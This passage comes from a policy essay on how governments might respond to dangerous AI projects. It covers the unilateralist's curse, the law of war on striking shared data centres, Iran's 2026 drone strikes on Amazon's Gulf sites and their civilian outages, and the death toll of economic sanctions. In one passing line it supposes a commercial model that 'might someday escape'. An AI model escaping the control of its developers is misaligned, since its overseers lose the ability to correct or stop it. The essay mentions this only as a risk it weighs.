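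Sharing evidence would help if governments were willing to reveal what their spies had found. Each government could also demand stronger evidence before acting, on the assumption that its own estimate of the action's value is the highest. In one version of the model, in which most possible actions have values near zero, each actor should act only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54 when there are two actors, or more than 1 when there are four. The actors could also agree in advance to follow a majority vote or the decision of an existing institution.

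An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) discusses whether to give a vote only to those able to act or to everyone the action would affect. The difference would be large in an AI emergency, since few governments could disable a foreign data centre but millions of people might depend on it. The paper leaves open both this question and whether a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result should have a vote.

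It also admits that history complicates its argument, because many people who defied their contemporaries turned out to be right, including Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War. A reply called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes this admission. The objection is reasonable for science and journalism, but less persuasive for attacks on a nuclear power's data centres, where one mistake could outweigh many successes.

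The model's assumption of independent errors is a more serious weakness. Allied governments share intelligence, so they may all make the same mistake, and a vote among them would not correct it. Governments also pursue their own interests, so one might attack a rival's project even if it correctly judged that the attack would leave the world worse off.

### What the law of war allows

The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A state that bombed a data centre in peacetime would probably have to argue that it was preventing an imminent attack, and lawyers disagree about when that argument justifies force.

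Once states are fighting, the law of war applies to each attack. As Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains, it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. Three of its principles matter most here:

- Necessity allows only the force needed for a legitimate military purpose.
- Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives. A building qualifies if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" and destroying it would bring a "definite military advantage".
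- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm.

Suppose an AI developer rents half the machines in a data centre, and the other half store hospital records and process bank payments. If an enemy's armed forces are using the developer's model to choose targets, the building is probably a military objective. The building is much harder to classify that way if the developer is training a commercial model that might someday escape. Just Security notes that the military use has to be current or planned, so a data centre doesn't qualify merely because someone once trained a military model there.

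The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian. The law is therefore stricter than the expected-loss sum, which can justify a narrow attack when the chance of catastrophe is only 5%. The law prohibits attacks whose military advantage is speculative.

Even if the building is a military objective, lawyers disagree about whether damage to its civilian parts, such as hospital and bank servers, counts when judging proportionality. The United States and Israel do not count it, because they regard the whole building as the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross does count it, and under its view the attacker must also consider more precise methods, such as a cyber operation against the developer's servers.

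Both views count deaths and injuries that the attacker could have foreseen, including indirect ones. The attacker must therefore consider harm to patients if the hospitals would lose critical services. Losing access to a bank account doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. These harms are hard to foresee because outsiders can seldom find out which services run in a particular building.

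Moffet and Travers (2026) take a stricter position in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, arguing that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centres because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building. They want states to keep military and civilian computing in separate buildings. South Korea did this with its defence data centre, and according to Just Security, a North Korean attack on it in 2017 left civilian data and services unaffected.

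The same separation would help with frontier AI, because stopping a site that only trained models would harm far fewer people. Moving data centres away from cities would protect neighbours from an explosion, but hospitals would still lose the records they kept at those sites.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran's 2026 attacks on Amazon's cloud business in the Gulf give some idea of how bystanders fare in practice. They were the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR).

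On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it too. Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres that should keep working if another zone fails. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reported that the drones badly damaged two of the three zones in the UAE. Some of the damage came from the water used to fight the fires.

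About 60 Amazon services went down in the region, according to 404 Media. Adevărul's *Atacurile cu drone paralizează serviciile bancare din Emirate* lists many of the businesses that had problems that week. The table combines that article's account with later reports.

| Service | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Careem, taxis and deliveries | App unavailable | Working again by 3 March |
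| Sarwa, investments | Outage reported on 2 March | Back on 3 March |
| Emirates NBD, a bank | Trouble with telephone services on 2 March | Fixed on 3 March |
| Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank | Mobile app and call centre unavailable | Unclear |
| Amazon's UAE region | Two of three zones badly damaged | Still disrupted on 11 March; one zone's data never restored |
| Amazon's Bahrain region | Damaged in March, unavailable from April | Still unavailable in September |

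A person familiar with the situation told Reuters that the Amazon outages had affected some banking, though they may not have caused every failure on the list.

In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or any data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes this loss as permanent. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, most of the Bahrain customers had followed Amazon's advice to move their work elsewhere before a second zone there failed in April. Amazon planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

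So some businesses were working again within two days, while six months later others had permanently lost data. Much depended on whether they had copies of their data elsewhere. The known failures were mostly in payments, transport and deliveries, so we can infer little from them about what would happen if a hospital lost its records. They do suggest that a *C* of 1 is too low for a strike on a shared commercial site. Raising it to 100 in the example would double the narrow measure's threshold to 6.7%.

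Iranian state television claimed that the strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military activities, but Just Security points out that an attacker must establish this role before attacking. There is no public evidence that any armed force was using these centres, and the analysis concludes that nobody can yet say definitively whether the strikes were lawful. Moffet and Travers think the strikes were probably war crimes. They had too little information to judge the American and Israeli bombing of at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

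A state worried about a rival's AI project might be tempted to repeat Iran's mistake of attacking a site because it suspected something dangerous inside. UNIDIR also warns that because cloud companies spread work across borders, a state trying to cut off an enemy's computing could end up bombing neutral countries.

Since the strikes, the UAE has considered dispersing a major AI data-centre project and putting parts of it underground, much as Mazarr recommends for the United States.

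### Comprehensive and targeted sanctions

Economic sanctions have a much longer record than attacks on data centres. Comprehensive sanctions cut off most of a country's trade and finance, while targeted sanctions, such as the American chip restrictions on Zhipu, apply to particular people, companies or goods.

Governments began to favour targeted sanctions after the 1990s, when critics said the embargo on Iraq had killed hundreds of thousands of children. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the best-known survey behind that claim. By then the controversy had changed how governments designed sanctions.

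More recent evidence suggests that sanctions can still be very deadly. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They estimate that sanctions the United States or the EU imposed without the UN caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with a likely range of 368,000 to 761,000. This is similar to some estimates of total deaths from wars. Children under five accounted for about half of the deaths from all sanctions since 1970.

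Infant mortality was about 6% higher in the first three years of economic sanctions and about 10% higher after seven years. The study did not cover cuts to aid, but Stanford University (2025) reports that in poor countries, aid sanctions lasting at least five years can undo 64% of the progress made against deaths in pregnancy and childbirth.

Rodríguez and colleagues found no detectable effect on deaths from UN sanctions. Most UN sanctions in recent years are designed to spare civilians, so this may mean that targeting works, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out serious harm. The data are also observational, and statistical methods may not fully separate the effects of sanctions from those of the bad policies that sanctioned governments often have.

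Both broad and targeted sanctions have low measured success rates. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of 204 cases since the First World War at least partly successful. Robert Pape had reviewed the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a research group that studied UN targeted sanctions, found that they changed the target's behaviour about 10% of the time and constrained what it could do a little over a quarter of the time.

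These figures come from different cases and use different definitions of success, so they don't show which kind works better. Targeted sanctions are better at denying a government something than at changing its mind, which is the more useful finding for AI. Chip controls are mostly meant to deny, and people can live without AI chips, so the mortality estimates don't apply to these controls. The estimates are much more relevant to the trade embargoes that Leahy and Alfour suggest using against a country that pursues superintelligence. Such an embargo might last for years, with deaths rising the longer it went on, and its purpose would be to change the mind of a government that might think its survival depended on continuing.
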